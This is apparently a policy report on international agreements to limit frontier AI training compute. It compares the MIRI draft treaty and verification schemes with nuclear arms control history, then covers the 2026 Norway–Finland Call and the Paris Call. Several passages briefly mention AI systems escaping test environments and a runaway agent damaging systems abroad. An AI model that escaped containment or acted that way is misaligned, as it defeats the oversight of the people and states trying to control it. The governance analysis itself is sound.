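A site with 960 chips is hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They also cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has identified hold only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large ones. The 960 chips for this run would be about one in 21,000 of that total, so inspectors would depend on sales records and informants.

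A site with 100,000 chips would be hard to overlook, but it could complete a forbidden run in seven hours, or about 1% of a month. An inspector who visited monthly could easily miss the run. Even if a verifier could explain 98% of the site's work that month, the remaining 2% would be enough for two such runs. Checks at a site of this size would have to be continuous and almost complete.

A higher limit would reduce both problems and so be easier to check, but it would also permit more capable models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 96,000 chips for a month, which satellites could detect, and would occupy the larger site for 29 days. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. For example, 5,000 chips running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

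Existing rules allow far more computing than the lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The new American rule lets a Chinese company rent about 750 H100s in one data centre without a licence, and at 40% utilisation those chips would reach that limit in under six weeks.

### The strictest draft

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. It revises the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It by making the international body less centralised and giving American and Chinese intelligence agencies a larger role. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states could join.

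| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no need to report |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code and data in advance, use only listed techniques, and need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues describe the upper limit as slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). This description understates how strict the limit is, because the largest models of the time had used more than ten times the proposed amount. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, mentions an estimate that about 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4.

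Under the draft, owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Governments would have 120 days to locate and consolidate all such clusters. But under the expected timeline in the draft's appendix, they would register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would need up to two years for the rest. On that timeline, every government with many small clusters would miss the 120-day deadline.

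The agreement would also ban or closely monitor research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips and into training across scattered sites. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some companies. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in publications by six companies, and allowed for other companies that publish no such lists.

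A government that suspected a violation could demand an explanation within five days or request an inspection, which the accused state would have to allow within 24 hours. But the executive council must approve every inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse an inspection, although Scher notes that nobody has yet used its short-notice inspections.

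If persuasion and sanctions failed, a member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities concerned. The other members would have promised in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. This is close to MAIM with a legal procedure added. It has the same weakness, because a nuclear power might not consider itself bound by that promise once its data centre had been attacked.

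A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues admit that these barriers may not hold and mention stronger ones, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

In a version of the paper published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still believe the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but they acknowledge that governments are not ready and see no political will for it. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with declarations and chip tracking, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are discussing would be a small part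 of those early stages.

### What national programmes could still do

Under this draft, a government could keep its data centres and run every model that existed when the agreement began. Companies could keep selling access to chatbots. Scientists could apply AI to medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks. The technical body could authorise training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as self-driving vehicles. Factories could still make AI chips of existing designs, perhaps up to an annual limit.

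No government could build a general-purpose model better than those that already existed, although doing so is the main purpose of many national programmes. A European gigafactory with 100,000 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about four minutes, so almost any serious training there would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. The partners would have spent billions on a facility for running models that others had built. They would also have little say in changing the rules, because the executive council could amend the agreement without the other members' consent.

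An agreement could check developers' safety practices instead of limiting the size of models. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a frontier model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. France or the Emirates could then train models of any size, provided they tested them.

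Inspectors would have to confirm that the model a developer tested was the one it later released. They could run the test in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. They could then check that the released model had the same code and learned weights. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this method soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state. The owner of a hidden site could still skip the tests.

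The choice between the two agreements depends largely on how far governments trust the tests. Inspectors can count operations without understanding the model, but the count is only a rough guide to danger. Tests measure danger more directly, but evaluation methods are still immature, and a model that passes may later prove dangerous. Scher and colleagues want a cap because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. A government that finds this too pessimistic has a good reason to prefer tests, which would let its own programme grow.

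### How the checks could fail

Better algorithms would gradually make any fixed cap ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a month's work for 960 chips would need 320 chips after one year, 36 after three and 12 after four, which is fewer than the 16 that anyone could own without supervision. A sudden discovery could be worse, because inspectors would have no warning. This is why the draft restricts research, a step Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited about".

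Research is harder to monitor than chips. According to Scher, about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that used fewer than eight H100 chips, and he knows of no way to find all clusters that small. But he argues that many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so researchers eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. He also expects prison sentences and lost investment to cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the four years in the calculation would become 40 to 400. Progress might slow less than that, especially if AI systems did the research.

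Developers can also improve a model after its main training, by training it further or giving it more computing time per problem. The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training covers some of these improvements, but not those from better prompts, which need no training. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because once such a model exists, governments would also have to monitor its use, which is more intrusive. In August 2025 they thought existing systems were not obviously capable of advancing AI research much on their own. By June 2026, Scher expected that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of that research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement began. The draft agreement may therefore already need the more intrusive controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

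Scher and colleagues would protect military and commercial secrets from inspectors by using more automated monitoring and sending fewer foreign visitors to sensitive sites, but concede that other members might find this unfair. Citizens may also object, because the agreement would let states track researchers and centralise computing. Baker and colleagues would monitor only large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. Scher and colleagues argue that an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people might control a superintelligence, but this will convince only readers who think superintelligence is near.

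Hidden sites are the hardest problem to solve. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus mostly on monitoring known facilities, although the search for unknown ones fails first as the limit is lowered. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Just 1% of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, would be enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to find the hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. A secret stock would also lose its value in time because AI chips typically last only a few years, but its owner would need it for only a month to complete such a run.

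## What nuclear arms control shows

The United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War, and from 1963 they also agreed on ways to limit the danger. Their record is the best available evidence on whether rivals can jointly limit the dangers of a technology while each keeps building it. They succeeded several times, but no agreement before 1987 reduced either arsenal.

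### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at nuclear arms control was also the most ambitious. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the State Department asked a group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer how the world might control them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes their proposal, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and run every plant with a possible military use. States could keep civilian research and power stations, using material from the Authority. The Authority would spread its own plants among several countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

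Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen largely because Congress would accept him, presented a harsher version that June. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them, and a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would destroy all their bombs within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union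 and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin had been committed to building his own bomb since August 1945 and didn't want foreign inspectors. Soviet leaders would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to their state's survival. Many American officials also expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart. But two of the government's senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Both countries continued their programmes throughout the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

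The planners also wrongly believed that uranium was rare enough to control and that they could "denature" it to make it unusable in weapons. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) notes that prospectors had found much more uranium by the 1950s. Denaturing turned out to be impossible. A treaty that depended on AI chips being scarce could rest on a similar mistake.

The Baruch Plan is a poor precedent for jointly controlling AI while governments build their own, because it would have required states to give up the dangerous part of their nuclear programmes. The MIRI draft on superintelligence is the AI proposal most similar to it in that respect, though the draft would let countries keep their data centres.

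### After Cuba: a hotline and a partial ban

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, without either side giving up any weapons. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship in the Mediterranean, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet government that the planes leaving American aircraft carriers were only going to investigate.

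In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been discussing a complete ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections to check for underground tests, which can resemble earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Leaving out underground tests made inspections unnecessary, because each side could detect tests elsewhere from outside the other's territory, using air samples and other sensors. Summerscales credits this remote monitoring with ending the long deadlock over inspectors on Soviet soil.

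The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it hardly slowed the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it, though only underground. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the open air for years.

So the signatories limited a danger while continuing to build weapons. The ban was possible because outsiders could detect violations and because weapons designers could do most of their work another way. A similar agreement on AI might forbid developers to test hacking agents on machines connected to the internet but allow tests on sealed networks. Victims would notice many violations, although tracing them to a developer would be harder than tracing fallout to a test site.

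### The non-proliferation bargain

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which grew out of an Irish initiative, opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but could not help others get them. Every other member gave up the right to nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology.

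In Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members agreed to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline or numerical targets. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also bring these negotiations to a conclusion, but the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have kept their arsenals. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that France now plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing the arsenal's size.

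Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low, since many countries also relied on American or Soviet protection or found a bomb too expensive. But it let states such as Japan and Germany build large nuclear industries without alarming their neighbours, which is the most encouraging part of the record for governments that want both joint control of AI and their own AI programmes.

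Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the states with the most dangerous programmes accepted the fewest duties, and after more than half a century the other members are still waiting for them to disarm. A European or Gulf state that agreed to forgo frontier AI on similar terms would have good reason to insist on deadlines for the commitments made in return.

### How inspectors check nuclear material

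The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A treaty member that has no nuclear weapons first declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility. Inspectors then visit to confirm that each facility matches its design.

Operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does. They record everything that enters or leaves, periodically measure what they have, and calculate the material unaccounted for:

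opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg, but its operators measure 517 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb, so the gap is not alarming by itself and may be a measurement error. If the operators of a larger plant handled 8,000 kg a year and could measure it only to within 1%, they could not rule out a loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

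Inspectors check the accounts against the material by counting and weighing items, measuring radiation and taking samples. They also leave seals and cameras behind. According to Summerscales, all inspectors train at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. AI inspectors would probably also have to learn from the organisations that build the most dangerous systems.

If a state breaks the rules, the agency's director general reports to its Board of Governors, which has 35 members. The Board can demand that the state correct the violation and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Any permanent member of the Council can veto a penalty, a power Baruch tried to remove.

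Nuclear material accounts cover only what a state declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. States responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and access to undeclared places, but each state chooses whether to accept it. The worst failure of nuclear safeguards came from hidden sites, which are also the hardest problem for limits on AI.

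None of this restrains the five recognised nuclear powers much. They open some civilian plants to the IAEA, but the agency has no authority over their weapons. Støre compares his proposed institution to the IAEA, but he is asking for something the IAEA has never done, because the frontier AI developers are in the two countries that would most resemble these exempt states.

### Caps first, cuts later

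The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), held from November 1969 to May 1972, produced a treaty on missile defences and a five-year agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Article IV of that agreement allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles and launchers. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them.

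The agreement did not limit the number of warheads per missile. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. It had 1,000 silos for its Minuteman missiles before and after the agreement, but by 1975 the missiles in 550 of them carried three warheads each, which raised the total from 1,000 warheads to 2,100. The Soviet Union soon did much the same. A cap on training compute could fail in a similar way if developers learned to get more capability from each operation.

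Public estimates of the two arsenals vary, particularly for the Soviet Union, so the totals here are rounded.

| Year | American and Soviet (later Russian) warheads | Main agreements in the decade that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | None |
| 1960 | 20,000 | Hotline and Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), NPT (1968) |
| 1970 | 38,000 | SALT I (1972) |
| 1980 | 55,000 | INF Treaty (1987) |
| 1990 | 55,000 | START I (1991) |
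| 2000 | 23,000 | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (2002) |
| 2010 | 10,000 | New START (2010) |
| 2020 | 8,000 | Extension of New START (2021) |

The total peaked at more than 60,000 around 1986, about twice what it had been when the hotline opened. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concedes that SALT did not cut arsenals but argues that it prepared the way for treaties that did. This is plausible, because negotiators and satellite analysts gained years of practice. But other causes also contributed. The steepest reductions came after a reformer, Mikhail Gorbachev, became Soviet leader and the Soviet Union then collapsed. In 1991 both sides also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections. Expecting a modest AI agreement to grow into a strict one therefore also means expecting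 a political change of that size.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 land-based missiles while continuing to modernise those on submarines and bombers. The Soviet Union admitted American inspectors to its missile bases for the first time, and each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the difficulty of distinguishing SS-20 missiles, which Moscow had to scrap, from SS-25s, which it could keep and which looked the same from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, without opening a warhead and revealing its design.

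The two governments also tried out a verification method before relying on it. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculated the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The governments agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

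American and Chinese engineers could run a comparable experiment on two data centres filled with old chips, one in each country, long before their governments agreed on any limit.

### A ban without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when states skip verification. Its parties promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they created no inspectorate to check compliance. A state that suspected another of violating the ban could complain to the Security Council, where the accused state might hold a veto.

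The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments strongly suspected a violation but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

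Biological research has more in common with AI development than missiles do. A laboratory is small, its equipment has peaceful uses, and work on a vaccine can look like work on a weapon. Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because inspectors might have exposed American companies' trade secrets and still missed violations. American AI companies could raise the same objection today.

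The convention helped make germ weapons disreputable, and most members appear to have complied. However, many of them had little use for such weapons anyway. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. An unverified promise on AI would be most reliable where a government had already decided it didn't want the system.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

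Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed before the treaty ended, The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, reports. It adds that in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine but promised to respect the caps. The US compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, found that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". So the caps apparently held, or nearly held, for several years without on-site inspections. But both countries had decades of experience monitoring each other's silos and submarines, and no government yet has comparable experience with AI.

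Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, again without verification. According to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026), President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. Six days after the treaty lapsed, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. This is again a stag hunt, and neither side is bound to continue. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster if Washington expanded first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* describes both countries as poised to deploy more.

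The United States wants a new treaty that covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage" and says that the two larger nuclear powers should make cuts first, Liang reports. Negotiators of a cap on AI would face a similar objection, because a state that is catching up has little reason to accept a limit that preserves its rivals' lead.

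Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day Trump and Xi talked about AI. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Reagan and Gorbachev issued the same sentence in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty two years later, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. The five recognised nuclear powers also endorsed it in January 2022, but achieved nothing afterwards. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the new declaration useful but "woefully insufficient" and notes that the five have had a formal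 dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. Formal negotiations had not begun by December.

### How far the analogy holds

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium and plutonium, and in some ways they are easier to control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, whereas plutonium stays usable for thousands.

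Enrichment levels help inspectors tell civilian uranium from weapons material. Most nuclear power stations run on fuel enriched to less than 5%, while a weapon normally needs about 90%. AI chips can't be sorted this way, because the same chips can run a chatbot or train its successor.

Ownership is a smaller difference between nuclear technology and AI than it first appears. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that states controlled early nuclear technology, while companies lead in AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the need to restrict companies as well as governments as a similarity, which is right for nuclear power, where many operators are private. The larger difference is financial. Missiles earn no revenue, so a government that agreed to build fewer could save some of its budget. An AI company that agreed to train smaller models would lose customers,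 and its government would lose tax revenue.

INF inspectors could watch a missile burn and know that it was gone, but no inspector could confirm that a developer had deleted every copy of a model. An agreement on AI therefore has to take effect before training or focus on the hardware that runs the model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, and that nobody has an equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it occurs. This is a strong objection to agreements on how models must behave, but a weaker one to limits on compute, which inspectors can measure physically.

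AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. At the rate of algorithmic progress that the MIRI draft assumes, the compute needed for a given level of capability would have fallen about sixteenfold during the two and a half years of the SALT talks. Nuclear negotiators faced a slower version of this problem with multiple warheads. They created a standing commission where the two sides could discuss compliance in private. An AI agreement would need a similar body with the power to revise limits every few months.

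The last difference Zaidi and Dafoe list worries me more for its effect on motives than for its technical content. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, further warheads add little to its security.

Beyond a certain point, more nuclear weapons added little value, so a superpower could accept a cap without giving up much. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable plateau in the value of AI. If leaders believe each improvement brings them closer to a decisive strategic advantage, a cap at any level will seem like a large sacrifice.

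### An IAEA, an NPT or a joint programme for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology as well as police it, so national programmes could continue. It would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes, begin with remote checks and only later audit data centres.

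Critics say that states don't agree on the danger of AI, that software is intangible and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that testing will supply evidence of the danger, that training requires huge, visible machines, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. His point about training assumes that frontier models will keep needing ever more compute. The IAEA's early history supports his case for patience. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the 193 UN members have since joined the agency. But promoting peaceful nuclear technology carries risks. Summerscales notes that India and Pakistan received peaceful nuclear assistance under the American Atoms for Peace programme and later built weapons.

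Belfield's second proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement, is modelled on the NPT. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a concrete reason to join, and it might be a good deal for Brazil or the Emirates. China would be harder to persuade. The United States now restricts chip sales to China regardless of China's safety rules. Under Belfield's scheme, it would have to start selling to China once China was certified, or admit that certification was not the real condition. China is also making the offer less valuable each year by working to produce its own chips.

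Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with companies, at a few heavily guarded sites. He argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than separate projects run by companies or single states. The partnership would reduce the number of racers, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this lowers the risk of disaster when teams are bitterly hostile. But China would probably see the partnership as an alliance formed to defeat it, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase.

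Allies also have reason for caution. Britain paused its own bomb programme during the Second World War and joined the American one as a junior partner. In August 1946, Truman signed an Atomic Energy Act that cut off the exchange of nuclear secrets even with Britain. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. A government that gave up its national AI programme for a place in an American one would need rights to the results that a later Congress or president could not easily cancel.

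### Do crises produce agreements?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The usual examples are the US-Soviet hotline and the partial test ban, which both followed within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis.

The response to the Chernobyl disaster was even faster. A reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. By 26 September, states had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later. Parties may go on building reactors, but if an accident might send a significant amount of radiation across a border, they must promptly tell other countries what happened, when and where.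 The convention is probably the closest precedent for the warning channel between Washington and Beijing, and it avoids one of that channel's difficulties because the duty to notify depends on an accident's effects abroad, whatever its cause.

Other crises did not lead to arms control agreements. Zaidi and Dafoe show that the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made radical proposals respectable, but the Baruch Plan was still not adopted. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the second SALT treaty, and the United States never ratified it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it harder to restart inspections under New START. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk led to no agreement because the government responsible hid the cause.

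The Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl made both sides fear a shared danger, whereas the invasions of Afghanistan and Ukraine convinced one side that the other was a threat. An AI accident could have either effect. If a runaway agent damaged systems in both the United States and China, their leaders might cooperate, but if an American agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might treat it as an attack. The events of 2026 don't settle which effect is more likely. The incident channel came two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, but Trump and Xi had agreed in May, before the break-in, to resume talks.

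The agreements that followed Cuba and Chernobyl also required governments to give up little, and much of the preparation was already done. Diplomats had been working on a test ban for years. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, more than a year before the reactor exploded, so the convention's drafters could start from those.

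## How small and medium powers can start an agreement

States without a leading AI programme can draft an AI agreement and recruit support for it, so that a text is ready if the strongest powers come to want one. An initiator is a state that does this before those powers have agreed to anything, and Norway and Finland took on the role in September 2026. The IAEA's guidelines laid similar groundwork for the Chernobyl convention.

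### What the Call asks for

The Call asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

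They do not ask for a pause. In *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), Finnish president Alexander Stubb said that the world could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he thought cooperation was the best way forward. Støre went slightly further, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control. The text includes nothing about who would judge that pace.

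Twenty-two leaders signed at the start. They represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Press counts vary by one or two. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important countries that had not signed as of 22 September. Leaders of other countries can still sign.

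The Call has no legal force. It creates no agency or compulsory tests, and it leaves the thresholds for governments to negotiate (Hindustan Times, 2026). Even so, Trump told the UN General Assembly the next day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026).

### The Paris Call

France did not sign in September, but President Emmanuel Macron was already working on something similar. On 9 November he brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, in Paris and online. In his post about the meeting, which NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces, he listed three priorities: independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

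The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies and four research or campaign groups. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first supporters, but the Canadian list does not include it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did take part in the meeting and argued for closer exchanges on risk assessment. She also stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

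Of the six governments that signed the Paris text, only France had not already signed the Call. The main change is that Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and the Canadian developer Cohere also signed. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Signatories also agreed to work on a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that outsiders could compare models. American companies have therefore accepted, at least on paper, much of what their government refuses to discuss multilaterally. But Google and Meta did not sign, and the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

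Both France and Canada were paying for national programmes at the same time. In June, Macron said that France would increase funding for its own AI industry so that it would not fall behind if international cooperation broke down, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Paris Call, which Cohere also signed. Neither programme is large enough to frighten Washington or Beijing, so hedging in this way probably does little harm to the negotiations. It would do more harm if the United States or China did it.

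### An initiator's work

A country that wants to start an agreement has to describe a problem that the strongest powers recognise as their own. The Call focuses on AI systems escaping from test environments, which worries the United States and China as much as Norway, and it does not blame any company or country.

It then needs a text short enough for a busy leader to accept, and people willing to sign it. Støre did some of the recruiting by text message. Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Friends are the easiest people to recruit this way, but a proposal that only friends support is easy to dismiss as a bloc's project. Eleven of the 20 countries are European. The other nine include Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, a respectable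 spread, but none is in Latin America or among the largest Asian countries.

The proposal also needs a forum where states can negotiate and decide. Støre and Stubb launched the Call at the UN headquarters but left the choice of forum open by referring to "existing international mechanisms".

Finally, the initiator has to let the great powers join without admitting defeat. The lack of thresholds and the lack of a pause both help, as does flattery. The day before the launch, Carney named the United States, China, France and Canada as the countries at the forefront of AI and said they "must join forces" on regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*.

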